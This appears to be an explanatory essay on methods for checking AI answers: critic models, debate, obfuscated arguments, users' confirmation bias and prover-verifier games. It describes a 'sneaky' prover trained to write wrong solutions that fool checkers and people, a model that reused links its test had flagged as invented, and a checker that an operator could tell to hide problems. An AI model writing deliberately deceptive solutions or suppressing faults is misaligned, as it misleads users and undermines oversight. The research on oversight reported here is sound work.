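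Finding a specific fault can be harder for a model than solving the problem. In a 2025 study by Sinha and colleagues, models had to find inputs that made faulty programs give the wrong result. The best model, o3-mini, succeeded with fewer than 9% of the programs, although judging by its ratings, it could have solved about 48% of the problems from scratch. Later models are far more capable, so that rate is out of date. But a user still can't assume that a model capable of giving the advice can also find the faults in it.

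The 2026 work on smoothing includes a critic that searches for evidence. One model collects passages that support each conclusion from the pages a report cites, and another, the "skeptic agent", collects passages that limit or contradict it. Singha Roy and colleagues gave this evidence to the models that had written the reports and asked for a revision. Scores on expert-written criteria then rose by 4.4 points for Luna, from 68.3, and by 12.0 points for Sonnet 5, from 64.4. Revising without new material raised them by only 0.4 and 1.1 points. The collected passages helped about as much as the complete pages, at a fifth to a tenth of the length.

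This critic raises false alarms too. A person scored 73 conclusions by the same rules and agreed with 62% of the model's judgments that a conclusion was seriously overstated. Two people scoring the same conclusions also disagreed fairly often, so some of the other 38% are matters of opinion. The reader would still have to look at the evidence to tell those from the false alarms.

### Debate

A critic's objection may be wrong, and the adviser may have a good reply. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed letting the two sides keep arguing. In the simplest version, two models defend opposite answers to a question and take turns arguing and attacking each other's arguments. A judge who knows less than they do then picks the winner, which training rewards. The hope is that lies are harder to defend than to expose, which would make arguing for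 the truth the best strategy.

In a debate about the lemon drink, one model might argue that it's safe to take the tablets because the two products treat different symptoms. The other would reply that the drink contains 1,000 mg of paracetamol and quote the packet. The first model would then have to dispute the ingredient list or concede, and the user would need to check only one line on the packet. In principle, debate can reduce a long argument to a single point that the judge can settle.

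Khan and colleagues tested debate in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Two models read a story and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judges couldn't read the story, but a program marked which of the debaters' quotations came from it. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who had neither the story nor the debate. When the researchers made the debaters more persuasive, the judges became more accurate, because the added persuasiveness helped the model arguing for the right answer more than it helped its opponent.

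The verified quotations matter a great deal because they give the judge reliable facts that neither debater could invent. An ordinary chatbot user wouldn't have them unless some other program checked the sources. In earlier experiments by Parrish and colleagues, reading a single argument for each side did not help people answer difficult questions about a text.

Researchers at OpenAI found another weakness in debate when people played the debaters. A dishonest debater can break a false claim into a long chain of plausible steps, one of which must be wrong. The honest debater may know the conclusion is false but be unable to find the bad step, and the judge can't tell the flawed argument from a sound one that the opponent merely dislikes. In *Debate update* (2020), Beth Barnes and Christiano call this the problem of obfuscated arguments.

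Debate also looks better in studies than it would be in daily use, because researchers often compare it with *consultancy*, in which one model argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. In a 2023 study by Michael and colleagues, in which people did the arguing, judges were right 84% of the time with debate and 74% with consultancy. But an ordinary chatbot chooses its own answer and is usually right more than half the time, so a judge can do quite well just by accepting it. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues said they knew of no published experiment in which human judges had done better with any such method than with a modern model that simply argued for the answer it preferred.

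### Judges who have already seen an answer

The judge in an ideal debate has no prior opinion and doesn't know which side the model favours, but a chatbot user usually reads the answer before looking for problems. Recchia and colleagues ran two experiments to test whether help with checking still works when the user has already read the answer.

In the first, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Alone, they got 55% right. They then questioned GPT-3.5, knowing that it was right most of the time, and could revise their answers. When asked directly, GPT-3.5 had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly. After the conversations, people got 71% right, slightly less than the 75% they would have got by accepting its direct answer every time.

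Before the conversation, half of these people also read two arguments written by a model, one for each answer, much like a debate with one turn per side. They did better than the others on the questions that GPT-3.5 had got wrong, but their overall accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

In 72 of the 192 cases where GPT-3.5's direct answer was wrong, people ended up with the right one. But in 20 of these, GPT-3.5's responses during the conversation had included arguments for the right answer, and in 12 others people had made a slip, already known the answer, broken the rules by looking it up, or learned nothing useful. In the remaining 40, they had noticed contradictions in GPT-3.5's responses or worked out the answer by asking in several ways. Skilful questioning therefore exposed about a fifth of the errors, and it would expose fewer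 if the model's wrong answers were more consistent.

The second experiment gave people much more time and better resources. The researchers paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban. For every question, the freelancers rated how likely each answer was, read GPT-4's answer and argument, and then searched the web for about 20 minutes. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. Half the freelancers also got a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its argument.

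| | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| GPT-4's answer accepted every time | 75% |
| GPT-4's answer, then web research | 74% |
| GPT-4's answer, its research questions, then web research | 73% |
| Web research without AI (10 people) | 73% |

People who researched GPT-4's answers did no better than if they had accepted them all. When GPT-4 was wrong, people became more confident in its answer after searching, even among those who could earn $15 for each right answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that fits what one already believes. Someone checking a long argument will often find that some of its statements are true, and may count these in favour of its conclusion.

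The research questions didn't help and may have hurt. They didn't make people more doubtful of GPT-4 when it was wrong, but they did make people less willing to believe it when it was right. Experts judged that only about 40% of the questions would lead a layperson in a useful direction, so a better critic might have helped.

Confirmation bias is a plausible explanation, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. Everyone in the two main groups saw GPT-4's answer before they searched, and the web may have misled people about these questions whatever they already believed. The ten people who worked without AI are too few to settle this, and the researchers didn't assign them at random. Their scores also varied widely, with two of them getting 90% and 88% right, more than any of the 106 freelancers who saw GPT-4's answers, and two others getting 50% and 58%.

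The results are still evidence against the assumption that a person who looks further will find the error. They also suggest that it may matter when people look. Someone who reads the packets before asking about the tablets has no answer to confirm yet, but none of these experiments compared reading first with asking first on the same questions.

### Training models to write checkable solutions

Critics and debates add text to an answer that already exists. A different approach is to train the model so that its own solutions are easier to check. Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), using school arithmetic problems with known answers. Their method adapts a game that Anil and colleagues had proposed in 2021. It has a strong model, the *prover*, which writes solutions, and a much smaller model, the *verifier*, which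 estimates whether a solution is right. Training goes in rounds:

1. The prover writes many solutions, and the researchers label each one right or wrong by comparing its result with the known answer.
2. The verifier learns from these examples to give right solutions high scores and wrong ones low scores.
3. The researchers train the prover in two roles. As a "helpful" prover, it earns a reward for right solutions that the verifier scores highly. As a "sneaky" prover, it earns a reward for wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly.
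4. The new solutions from both roles go into the next round, where the verifier learns to reject the errors that fooled it before.

The sneaky role makes the verifier harder to fool. Without it, the helpful prover might find a phrase or format that earns high scores whether or not the solution is correct. As the verifier improves, the helpful prover can raise its score only by writing solutions in which a weak checker can verify each step.

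No people took part in the training, but Kirchner and colleagues also tested its effect on human judges, who had limited time to check solutions from different rounds. The judges were more accurate on the helpful prover's solutions from later rounds than on its earlier ones, and less accurate on the sneaky prover's later solutions. So the method produces clearer correct solutions and, as a by-product, a model that is good at writing errors people miss. A developer can keep the sneaky prover away from users, but its success shows that a clear style isn't a reliable sign that a solution is right.

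A prover that the researchers trained only to get the right answer became the most accurate, but its solutions became harder to follow. People with limited time made nearly twice as many mistakes judging them as they did judging solutions from before that training. The prover from the game wrote solutions that were easier to check, but it was less accurate, a loss the researchers call a legibility tax.

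Whether it is worth giving up some accuracy for clearer answers depends on how much people check them. Suppose one model gets 50 answers in 1,000 wrong and readers catch 20% of those errors, while a clearer model gets 100 wrong and readers catch 60%. Readers miss 40 errors with either model. A reader who accepts every answer would miss twice as many errors with the clearer model, but one who catches 80% of its errors would miss only 20.

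One way to avoid losing accuracy is to leave the model's answer alone and change only the explanation, as Zhu and colleagues did with their rewriting methods. If the answer is already wrong, the new explanation can't correct it and can at best make the error visible.

The game also needs problems with known answers, because developers otherwise can't tell the verifier which solutions are right or reward the sneaky prover for being wrong. Arithmetic has plenty of such problems. For advice about changing jobs or choosing between two treatments, developers would have to rely on people's judgments, and the verifier would learn to miss the same errors that people miss.

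### Trusting the checker

A chatbot might add a note to its answer about the tablets: "A second model reviewed this advice and found no problems." Before relying on the note, the user has to believe that the second model can recognise this type of error, doesn't share the first model's mistakes, and was rewarded in training for finding faults rather than for sounding thorough. The user also has to believe that its operator hasn't told it not to report problems. A garage that instructs its chatbot to recommend new parts could give the second model the same instruction.

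A third model could review the second, but the same doubts would apply to it. The researchers who build these tools therefore compare the checker with something other than another model. Onweller and colleagues had people review 50 to 100 of their judging model's decisions, McAleese and colleagues planted bugs in code for the model to find, and Kirchner and colleagues used problems with known answers. These comparisons show how reliable a checker was on average on the material they covered. Someone using the finished product has to trust that the checker is as reliable on a question about cold remedies.

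Ordinary software requires less of this trust. The link tester that Rao and colleagues wrote is 83 lines long, so a programmer can read all of it, but it can check only whether a page opens. It also helps only if the model acts on the result. GPT-5-nano, a small model, ran the test, was told that a link was probably invented, and put the same link in its next draft, in some cases for up to 14 rounds. A user who knew only that the chatbot had tested its links would not have known that it kept using ones that failed.

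A user needs to trust a critic model least when its objection points to something outside both the critic and the model it is checking. If the critic says that a lemon drink contains paracetamol and that the packet lists the amount, the user can read the packet without knowing how reliable the critic is. If the critic raises no objection, the user has nothing to look up and can only take its word.
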